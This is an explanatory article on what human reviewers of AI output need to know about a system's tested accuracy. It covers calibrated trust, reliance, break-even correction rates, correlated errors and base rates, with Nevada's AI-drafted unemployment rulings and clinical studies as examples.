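# What a human reviewer must know about an AI's tested competence

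## Review of AI output and the idea of tested competence

In human review, a person checks the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it takes effect, and can accept, change or reject it. Radiologists review scans that software has marked, programmers review code that a model has written, and benefits officers review draft decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard against AI's risks. How well human review works depends partly on what the reviewer knows about the system's tested competence, meaning what evaluations have shown about how often, where and in what way the system succeeds or fails at the task.

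In the US state of Nevada, for example, when somebody appeals a decision about their unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In March 2026 the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation was about to introduce a Google-run tool that processes the hearing record and the documents, checks them against state law and drafts the ruling. The referee must sign the draft before it counts, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Gizmodo reported in *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (2024) that a referee who disagrees with the draft revises it, and that the department investigates the discrepancy.

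### Substantive and ceremonial review

Suppose two referees each review a draft ruling. The first finds it well written and signs. The second rereads the testimony and looks up the cited statute before signing. If the draft is right, both sign it and their files are identical. If it rests on the wrong statute, the first referee still signs, but the second rewrites the ruling. Only the second referee's review is substantive, because its result depends on whether the output is right. The first referee's review is ceremonial, since it ends in a signature either way.

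This test measures a review by its results, regardless of effort. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, describes substantive review as the active interrogation of evidence, uncertainty and reasoning, and warns that review becomes mere sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. Interrogation usually helps, but a referee can spend an hour on a draft with no way of seeing its flaw, and that hour changes nothing. Frequent rejection doesn't prove that a review is substantive either. A referee who sends back every tenth draft to look diligent is also performing a ceremony, because the choice of drafts has no connection with their errors.

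Most real review probably falls somewhere in between. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants caught some of the AI's errors but let most of them through. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one, a difference too small to mean anything.

Nevada officials point to the required signature as the safeguard. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human roles by their place in the causal chain and describes a mandatory sign-off as a gate, without which the process yields no decision. Legal definitions of oversight aside, the paper also observes that clicking "approve" on every decision without real judgment does not make someone an overseer, even if the click is required. A signature can therefore determine whether a ruling is issued even when the signer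 has not assessed what the ruling says.

A supervisor cannot tell whether review is working from how often reviewers approve. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. The final decisions are 100% correct if people reject only wrong answers and correct them, but 33.3% correct if they reject only right answers. By the same calculation, if a tool is right 90% of the time and a reviewer approves 90% of its drafts, between 80% and 100% of the final decisions are correct. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes better signs that review is working, including the quality of overrides, reports of near misses, and later analysis of whether reviewers could change outcomes.

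### How an evaluation produces a competence figure

Evaluators run an AI on cases with known right answers and report the share of its outputs that match. Nevada's department used old appeals. Its contract with Google required a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers had to deem the decision correct nine times out of ten.

Each step affects what the percentage means. Evaluators try to test a system on held-out cases, which were not used to build it, because a system can reproduce answers already in its data. Gizmodo reported that the Nevada tool would retrieve material from a database of state unemployment law and previous appeals. If a test appeal were also in that database, the tool could retrieve the old ruling, and a high score would be weak evidence of how well it would handle new appeals.

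Scoring raises a different problem because it depends on someone's judgment of what is correct. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, counts an output as correct when it matches human coders' labels, and cautions that some of those labels may be wrong. The Nevada figure also measures agreement with state workers.

The number of test cases also matters. A tool that gets 180 of 200 test appeals right has scored 90%, but with so few cases its long-run rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 93%. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) gave a figure of "99.99% accuracy" for the department's claims tool. A bare figure like this means little to a reviewer who does not know which cases the evaluators used, how many there were and who scored the results.

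A good test yields more than one number. Take those 200 appeals again, with invented results:

- **Overall accuracy.** The tool is right on 180 of the 200, or 90%. When somebody reports this figure to the reviewer, it becomes the stated accuracy.
- **Types of error.** Of the 20 wrong drafts, 15 deny benefits to people who qualify and five grant them to people who do not. Errors also differ in their cause. Nevada's real tests turned up two causes: the tool at times referred to an incorrect state law, and it did not gather information from all the appeal documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both faults had since been fixed.
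- **Accuracy by kind of case.** Half the appeals concern dismissals, and the tool gets 98 of those 100 right. The other half concern resignations, and it gets 82 right.
- **Tested confidence.** If the tool attaches a confidence level to each draft, evaluators can check the levels against the results. Confidence is calibrated when drafts marked 80% turn out right 80% of the time.

A referee who knows only the first of these facts has reason to be careful but doesn't know where. One who also knows the third would review dismissals quickly and resignations slowly. A referee who had heard about the two faults but was unsure of the repair would check the citation and the list of documents first.

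Agencies do not always publish even an accuracy figure. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reports that decision times fell by up to 75% and stresses that referees keep complete decision-making authority, but it does not report accuracy.

### Trust that matches capability

Facts about competence help only if they change how much the reviewer trusts the system. The standard account of this link comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers, done well before today's AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do.

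Overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, leads to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust, where trust falls short of capability, leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. In Nevada, an overtrusting referee would sign a wrongful denial, and the claimant might have no remedy. A lawyer with Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. A distrustful referee would redo every draft from scratch while claimants waited for their money, and might sometimes replace a right ruling with a wrong one.

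Besides whether the average level of trust is right, Lee and See consider its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. In the invented test above, a referee whose trust has high functional specificity would trust the dismissal drafts more than the resignation drafts.

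Without that specificity, review can become a formality even when the reviewer is well calibrated. Suppose a referee believes, accurately, that the tool is right 90% of the time, and applies that belief equally to every draft. No draft looks worse than any other, so the referee signs them all. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) reach the same point in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by considering the AI's errors. If the errors are random and nobody can detect them, people do best by always following the AI when it is better than they are on average, and never following it when it is worse. Case-by-case review helps only when at least some errors have a pattern that a person can recognise.

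### Four outcomes of taking advice

Trust is an attitude, and an observer cannot infer it from a signature. Reliance is what a person does with advice. A person can rely on advice without trusting its source. For example, someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer a question alone, show them the AI's answer, and then ask for a final decision. When the first answer and the AI's answer differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

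| Person's first answer | AI's answer | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Rightly keeping (correct self-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Takes the AI's answer | Wrongly switching (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Takes the AI's answer | Rightly switching (correct AI reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Wrongly keeping (under-reliance) |

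The table leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If both answer "eligible" and the final ruling is "eligible", the person may have relied on the AI or ignored it, and the record would look the same either way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes these cases from its measurements for that reason. The exclusion also matters for blame, because when both were wrong at the start, the person would have made the same mistake without the AI.

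A reviewer and an AI can agree on most cases. Suppose that over 100 yes-or-no appeals the AI is right on 90 and the referee, working alone, would be right on 85. Both are right on 78, only the AI on 12, only the referee on seven, and neither on three. They agree on 81 appeals, and the referee's signatures on those can't show whether the referee relied on the AI. Reliance affects the result only in the other 19. A referee who always gives way to the AI ends with 90 right rulings, one who never gives way ends with 85, and one who always picks the better answer ends with 97. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also bases its measure on the person's own first prediction, which allows researchers to compare actual results with the best that person and AI could reach together. Nevada's referees may well form a view at the hearing, before any draft arrives, but unless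 they write it down, nobody can later tell whether they agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

Published rates of over-reliance are not always directly comparable, because studies define the term differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted anyone who accepted a wrong output as over-relying on the AI, even if they had made the same mistake unaided. Another ten used the narrower definition in the table. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so the experiments are much better evidence about how people in general treat advice than about how referees or radiologists do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the wider field similarly, as mostly controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument.

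### Time, authority and access to the evidence

To review AI output substantively, a reviewer needs time, the authority to overrule the AI, and access to the evidence behind the output, as well as knowledge of the AI's competence. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. In Nevada, the obvious constraint is time. The tool drafts a ruling in about five minutes and human review adds 10 to 30, while a ruling without AI takes from 10 minutes to several hours. With careful review, the tool may save no time on the simplest appeals, and on long ones it saves time only if the referee doesn't go through the whole record again. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which studies policing, argues that general-purpose AI can deliver the promised automation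 only to the extent that oversight relaxes. That is too strong if reviewers know where errors are likely, because they can then spend their time checking citations or looking for missing documents. But test results will not help a referee who has only two minutes or cannot open the hearing record.

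## How an error rate should change a reviewer's decision

A reviewer who has the time, authority and evidence to overrule an AI still has to decide when to do it. Anyone who changes outputs will sometimes change a right one. The AI's error rate determines how many right outputs a reviewer can change before the review makes the work worse, and how strong the case against an output should be before the reviewer rejects it.

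### Final accuracy after review

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. The spoiling rate, *s*, is the share of the AI's right outputs that the reviewer makes wrong, and the correction rate, *c*, is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right. After review, the right outputs that survived make up *a*(1 − *s*) of the total, and the repaired ones make up (1 − *a*)*c*. So:

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

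Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 rulings and gets 900 right. A reviewer who corrects 45% of the 100 wrong drafts fixes 45 rulings. If the same reviewer also makes 5% of the 900 right drafts wrong, this adds 45 errors, and accuracy is still 90%.

Review improves on the AI's accuracy only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, review breaks even when (1 − *a*)*c* = *as*, or *c*/*s* = *a*/(1 − *a*). To break even, the correction rate has to be four times the spoiling rate for an AI that is right 80% of the time, nine times at 90%, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. A reviewer of a 99% accurate AI who wrongly changes 1% of its right outputs would therefore have to correct 99% of its errors to break even.

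*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The paper's counts are enough to calculate all three quantities. In the knee study 12 radiologists worked with a simulated AI, and in the colorectal study 21 endoscopists used a real one.

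| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy (*a*) | 80% | 73% |
| Correction rate (*c*) | 66% | 42% |
| Spoiling rate (*s*) | 20% | 5.5% |
| *c*/*s* | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Break-even *c*/*s* | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists caught a much larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone because they also changed a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones.

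In three of the seven studies, clinicians using AI did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone. In the other four, the AI alone did better than the clinicians, both with and without its help. In all four, clinicians kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right far more often than they gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. In the knee study, the counts were 238 and 21. Campagner and colleagues call the AI's lead over clinicians using it a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but their own counts are evidence against this explanation. These clinicians would have done better to correct the AI less often, or at least more selectively.

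### How much people rely on AI, and how well

On a yes-or-no question, the break-even condition is simpler. Overriding a wrong answer adds one right decision and overriding a right answer removes one, so the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone only if correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use this condition to build a framework that separates adherence, meaning how often people follow the AI, from how well people choose when to follow it.

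In the paper's main example, an AI gets seven of ten answers right, and a person follows seven of its answers and overrides the other three. The final score can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven the person follows. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks seven at random can expect 58%. By the same calculation, a referee who signs a random 90% of the drafts from a 90% accurate tool can expect 82%, barely above the worst possible result of 80%.

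A reviewer whose adherence (the share of the AI's answers they accept) is too low cannot improve on the AI's accuracy. A 90% accurate AI makes ten errors in 100 answers, so a reviewer who overrides 20 answers can be right about at most ten of them, and at best matches the AI's accuracy. In general, a gain is possible only if adherence exceeds 2*a* − 100%, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. That threshold is 80% for a 90% accurate AI and 40% for a 70% accurate one. High adherence doesn't rule out a gain unless the reviewer accepts every answer, because correctly overriding even one answer improves on the AI.

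Reviewers who follow most of an AI's recommendations can still make the final decisions less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the framework to a 2021 experiment in which people saw an AI's recommendations with explanations and followed 85.9% of them. People correctly overrode the AI in 4.1% of all cases and wrongly overrode it in 10.0%, which lowered accuracy from about 67% for the AI alone to 61.5%. Reviewers can also outperform the AI by luck. In the ten-answer example, a person choosing at random has an 18% chance of beating the AI, so an office that tests human review on a handful of cases learns very little from a good result.

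*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides the shortfall from the best possible result into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from failing to tell which cases to follow it in. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy can help a reviewer only with the first.

### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

Spoiling and correction rates describe a reviewer's whole record. In a single case, the reviewer thinks the answer is yes, the AI's answer is no, and one of them must be wrong.

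Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases, the reviewer working alone is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, so the reviewer is equally likely to err whether or not the AI does. The AI is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the AI is right in 18/26, or about 69%, of those.

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time overall is therefore right in only 31% of disagreements with the AI. If the reviewer has no other information, always deferring to the AI gives 90% accuracy, while siding with it in a random half of disagreements gives 85%.

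The referee usually has other evidence to consider. Before the referee looks further, the odds are 18 to 8 in the AI's favour, or 2.25 to 1. Suppose the referee then checks the draft's citations and finds that it relies on a repealed statute. If that flaw is ten times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones, the odds become about 4.4 to 1 against the AI, and the referee should overrule it. This calculation works only if the flaw did not already shape the referee's first opinion; otherwise it is counted twice. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the same referee would start from odds of about 25 to 1 in its favour and would need much stronger evidence to overrule it.

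Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly spots the algorithm's error. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. Such a fact justifies overriding even a very accurate system, but a vague sense that the output looks wrong seldom does. That sense is an even weaker reason to override if the reviewer has misjudged their own accuracy, as people often do.

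### Shared errors

Independence is a convenient assumption and often a false one. A blurred scan is hard for the radiologist and the software alike, and a misleading document can fool both the referee and the drafting tool. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for this. If the two error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then:

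share of cases both get wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

For error rates of 10% and 20%, the chance that the reviewer and the AI are both wrong is 2% plus 12% times ρ, the correlation between their errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic value for ρ. It compared people and AI models on 3,957 questions and found a correlation of 0.41. The people were online workers answering in groups of three, so the figure is only a rough guide for referees or radiologists.

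| AI 90% right, reviewer 80% right | Independent errors | Correlation 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 18% | 13.1% |
| Only the reviewer is right | 8% | 3.1% |
| Both are wrong | 2% | 6.9% |
| They disagree | 26% | 16.2% |
| AI is right when they disagree | 69% | 81% |
| Both are wrong when they agree | 2.7% | 8.3% |

Shared errors reduce the proportion of cases in which a reviewer can correct the AI from 8% to about 3%. At a correlation of two-thirds it would be zero, because the reviewer would miss every error the AI made. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. A reviewer who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation will think about one agreed answer in 37 is wrong, when the true figure is one in 12. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who make this mistake. As the overlap between what the person and the AI know increases,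 the pair beats either one alone over a narrower range of AI ability. Below that range the AI does more harm than good, and above it the AI does better without the person.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues found that radiologists and an AI missed some of the same breast cancers. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), they ran an AI called Mirai on 114,229 past mammograms that radiologists had read without it. The radiologists had missed 82 (37%) of the 223 cancers that Mirai scored as low-risk, compared with 66 (10%) of the 641 that it scored higher. A second reader who overlooks the same cancers as the first adds less protection than their separate accuracy figures suggest.

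A model usually makes some errors that a reviewer could correct. In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of questions, and only the model on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, but the automatic methods the researchers tried for choosing between the two did no better, on average, than the more accurate of the two alone.

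Seeing the AI's suggestions can also make reviewers less likely to correct its errors. When raters saw three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale, their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, which hid the loss of more than two-fifths of the useful corrections. The researchers caution that the comparison was not controlled, so the suggestions may not account for the whole drop.

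Knowing the AI's tested competence matters more when errors overlap. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove this for numerical forecasts. A person who knows exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth can profit from any new information in them. Someone who doesn't know needs a guarantee that using the AI will not backfire. If the AI's errors tend to offset the person's own, a minimal belief in its quality is enough. If the errors run in the same direction, a guaranteed gain requires:

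γ < δ × (noise in the person's forecasts ÷ total variation in those forecasts)

Here γ is the greatest overlap in errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the weakest relationship they consider possible between the AI's forecasts and the truth. The more the errors overlap, the more accurate the AI has to be, or the less accurate the person. Test results raise δ by ruling out the weakest relationships. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, at 0.96 on a forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments.

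### False alarms, misses and the base rate

Many AI tools flag some cases and clear the rest. Developers usually report sensitivity, the share of cases with the condition that the tool flags, and specificity, the share of cases without it that the tool clears. To apply either rate to a case, a reviewer would have to know already whether the case has the condition. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan needs to know what share of flagged patients don't have the condition, and for a cleared scan, what share of cleared patients do.

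These are the false discovery rate and the false omission rate. *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* defines the first as false flags divided by all flags, and the second as missed cases divided by all cleared cases. Both depend on the base rate, *p*, which is how common the condition is among the cases under review:

false discovery rate = (1 − specificity)(1 − *p*) ÷ [(1 − specificity)(1 − *p*) + sensitivity × *p*]

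false omission rate = (1 − sensitivity)*p* ÷ [(1 − sensitivity)*p* + specificity × (1 − *p*)]

Counting cases is easier than using the formulas. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity tests 10,000 people at a base rate of 1%, 100 of them have the condition, and the tool flags 90 of those. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 who don't have it, which is 495.

| Out of 10,000 cases | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
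|---|---|---|
| True flags | 90 | 1,800 |
| False flags | 495 | 400 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| Rightly cleared | 9,405 | 7,600 |
| False discovery rate | 85% | 18% |
| False omission rate | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 94% |

The tool is the same in both columns and its overall accuracy hardly changes, but a flag is probably wrong in the first setting and probably right in the second. A clearance is about 24 times as likely to be a mistake in the second setting as in the first. A reviewer who hears only "90% sensitivity" and overlooks the base rate, as people tend to, could easily assume that a flag is 90% certain to be right in either setting. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because at a base rate of 1%, a tool that cleared everybody would be 99% accurate.

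Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, describe a tool for spotting unsuspected blood clots in the lungs that is approved for sale in Europe and the United States. It has 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of scans show such a clot, 63% of the tool's flags are false. Studies submitted to regulators commonly use samples in which about half the patients have the disease, and in such a sample only 5% of the flags would be false.

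The false discovery rate alone doesn't support Klontzas and colleagues' conclusion that the hospital should not deploy the tool. Roughly one flag in three is a real clot, and a radiologist who knows this might gladly check three flagged scans to find one clot. The danger the researchers describe, of extra scans and needless blood thinners, is greatest when radiologists treat each flag as a diagnosis.

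### Unequal costs and limited checking time

Whether one true flag in three is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *M* be the harm from missing a real case and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. If the chance that a case is real is *q*, leaving it alone risks a harm of *qM*, and acting risks (1 − *q*)*F*. Acting is better when:

*q* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Byun and Wilder use a similar rule for investments, in which a project that pays 1 if it succeeds is worth funding when its chance of success is at least its cost.

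If a miss does 20 times the harm of a needless follow-up, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the example above, a flag at the 1% base rate has a 15% chance of being real, so the reviewer should follow it up even though it is probably false. If a miss does 50 times the harm, the threshold drops to about 2%. At the 20% base rate, a cleared case has a 2.6% chance of being a miss, which is above that threshold, so the reviewer should not accept a clearance without a further check. Sometimes a false alarm is the worse mistake. Klontzas and colleagues mention brain tumours, where a false alarm can lead to needless surgery. In that setting, a reviewer should want a probability well above one half before acting.

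Bernstein and colleagues object that such costs are hard to set and harder to justify, economically or ethically. They prefer to count errors and let each clinic weigh them. A clinic still weighs errors whenever it decides which cases a person will read. At one cut-off in their simulation, the AI would replace radiologists in reading 85,220 mammograms, 75% of the total. The radiologists had caught 141 cancers in that group, or one for every 604 mammograms. In the remaining 29,009, they had caught one for every 50. A clinic that adopts this cut-off has in effect decided that catching one more cancer is not worth 604 readings.

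A more cautious cut-off would remove only 36% of the mammograms, including 30 cancers that the radiologists had caught. If the lighter workload helped them find 30% of the 129 cancers they had missed in the remaining mammograms, that would make up for the 30 lost. The 30% detection figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true one.

The same reasoning applies when a reviewer must sign everything but can't check everything carefully. In the invented Nevada test, the tool was right on 98 of 100 dismissal appeals and 82 of 100 resignation appeals. A referee who corrects 45% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones adds nothing over all 200 appeals, because the ratio of those two rates is nine, which is the break-even ratio for a tool that is 90% accurate. On resignations the break-even ratio is about 4.6, so review raises accuracy from 82% to 86%. On dismissals it is 49, so the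 same review lowers accuracy from 98% to 94%. If the referee reviews only the resignations and signs the dismissals unreviewed, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, with half as many appeals to review.

This assumes that the referee's correction rate is the same in both groups, but it may well be lower where errors are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that radiologists reading mammograms missed a larger share of cancers in everyday screening, where about 1% of cases were cancers, than in a test set where cancers were much more common. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, a more accurate AI makes their task harder, because the break-even ratio rises and they catch a smaller share of the errors.

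## Telling reviewers one overall accuracy figure

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer knows how accurate the AI is and uses the number correctly. In practice, reviewers usually get the number in a single sentence, such as "this system is 90% accurate". Researchers have tested the effect of such a sentence by showing it to some people and not to others. A high figure tends to make people follow the AI more often, but there is little evidence that it helps them spot the AI's mistakes.

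### Combat identification aids

Some of the early experiments concerned a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query to a target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means that the target is a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had participants use a simulated version of this aid and told some of them how reliable it was.

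Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the final report on the Canadian defence project behind this work, explains how the researchers measured reliance. They recorded how often each participant shot at enemies and how often at friends. They then used signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, to calculate two quantities from those rates. Sensitivity is how well a person tells enemies from friends, and response bias is how ready the person is to shoot when in doubt. If the researchers know how common enemies are and how serious each kind of mistake is, they can calculate the best bias and compare it with the participant's.

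Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of silent targets are enemies and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The odds that a silent target is an enemy are then four to one, so a participant should hold fire only if the target's appearance is more than four times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. If 60% of silent targets are enemies, the odds are only 1.5 to one, and much weaker signs of a friend justify holding fire. A participant who uses the same threshold in both situations relies on the aid too much in one or too little in the other.

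Participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became more appropriate. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were not closely correlated. Bryant takes this to mean that a belief about reliability affects behaviour through trust, so a person can know the figure without acting on it.

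In a follow-up published in 2011, Neyedli and colleagues compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Participants' sensitivity increased when they saw a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the aid's identification of the target than when it showed the two separately.

These results are more encouraging than most later ones, possibly because of the task. Only the aid's silence was ambiguous, so the reliability figure in effect applied to that one signal. Participants could also see the target, which gave them separate evidence to weigh against the aid. By contrast, an overall accuracy figure for a tool that drafts benefit rulings covers every draft, and a reviewer may have no independent sign that a given draft is wrong.

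### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

The largest experiments on the question came a decade later. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 online workers in the United States to make 40 predictions each about whether a real speed dater would want to see a date again. For each prediction, participants read about the speed dater, including what the person valued in a partner and how they had rated the date. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

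Some participants heard nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large test, and saw a reminder with every prediction. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 held-out cases. They then picked 40 cases on which all four models gave the same answers, so everyone saw the same advice and only the stated accuracy differed. After 20 predictions, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

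Yin and colleagues measured how often people's final answers agreed with the model, and how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Before the feedback, participants who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no accuracy figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) puts the difference at about five percentage points, from roughly 75% agreement to roughly 80%.

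The stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation in participants' agreement and 6.1% of the variation in their switching. After feedback showed them the model's score, those shares fell to 0.7% and 1.4%, so the stated accuracy still mattered, but much less.

Two further experiments varied the model's score as well.

| People | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy at halfway | Effect of the stated figure after feedback |
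|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | None detected |
| (same experiment) | 60% or 90% | 100% | Still present |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Still present at all three levels |

In the last experiment, everyone saw the same advice in the second half, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the score people had just seen. Participants followed the model more after a high score than after a low one, whatever accuracy they had read at the start. Later, He and colleagues overstated the findings by writing that observed accuracy cancelled out the effect of the stated figure. The effect disappeared only when the stated figures were 60% and 90% and the model scored 55%. It remained at that score when the stated figures were 50% and 90%, and Yin and colleagues suspect the wider gap made it easier to detect.

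Whether participants were right to discount the stated figure depends on the score they saw. A model that is 90% accurate in the long run will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is no reason to disbelieve the 90%. Adding those 20 cases to the 500 in the original test lowers the estimate only to 89.6%. But a 90% accurate model would get 11 or fewer right only about once in 17,000 tries, so participants who saw a score of 55% reasonably ignored the stated 90%. A reviewer in an office could wrongly lose faith in a good tool because its first few outputs happened to be bad.

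In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. This was probably because the feedback also showed people their own scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten the model. When Yin and colleagues explored the data further, they found that participants seemed to compare the model's score with their own more than with the stated figure. The exception was the group that had read 90% and saw 55%. In that group, people who scored below 55% did not clearly increase their trust, although the model had done better than they had.

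*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they observed each affected their trust considerably more than the model's confidence in individual predictions did. The paper also reports that trust tended to grow with experience of systems that were at least 70% accurate and to shrink with experience of less accurate ones.

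Yin and colleagues measured agreement with the model, but did not report whether final answers were more often right. More agreement isn't always an improvement. In the first half of the 757-person experiment, a stated accuracy of 90% made people follow the model more, whether it was right on every case or on 55% of them, which is barely better than a coin toss. Participants couldn't know the model was that inaccurate until they received feedback.

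The experiments also provide little evidence about professionals. The participants were lay people who did the task in one sitting and could earn at most ten cents per correct prediction. That bonus did not detectably change how much they followed the model, but Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as those in a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might.

### Explaining what the figure means

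People may make poor use of an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. A study by He and colleagues tested this idea with loan applications. The 281 participants saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and decided whether to approve the loan. They then saw an AI system's recommendation and made a final decision. One group saw only the recommendation, another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the figure with an analogy. Depending on the participant, the analogy compared the system to a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

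| Information given | People | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and "75% accurate" | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, "75% accurate" and an analogy | 102 | 48% |

Neither the figure nor the analogies had a detectable effect on how often people followed the system. The difference between 54% and 55% could easily be due to chance. The analogy group's lower score is statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies made people more aware that the system could fail, and so they trusted their own judgment instead. That explanation is uncertain, because the analogy group did not follow the system significantly less.

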